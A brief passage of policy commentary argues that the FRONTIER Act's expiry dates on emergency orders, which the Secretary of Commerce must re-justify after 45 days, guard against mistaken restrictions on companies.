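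Some dangers would still fall outside the rules. To act on one, a regulator would need an emergency power based on a direct judgement of risk, which would be uncertain. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates are a sensible safeguard against mistakes. If the Secretary of Commerce had to justify an order again after 45 days, a mistaken one would restrict a company for weeks rather than years, and officials could act on evidence too weak to support a permanent ban.
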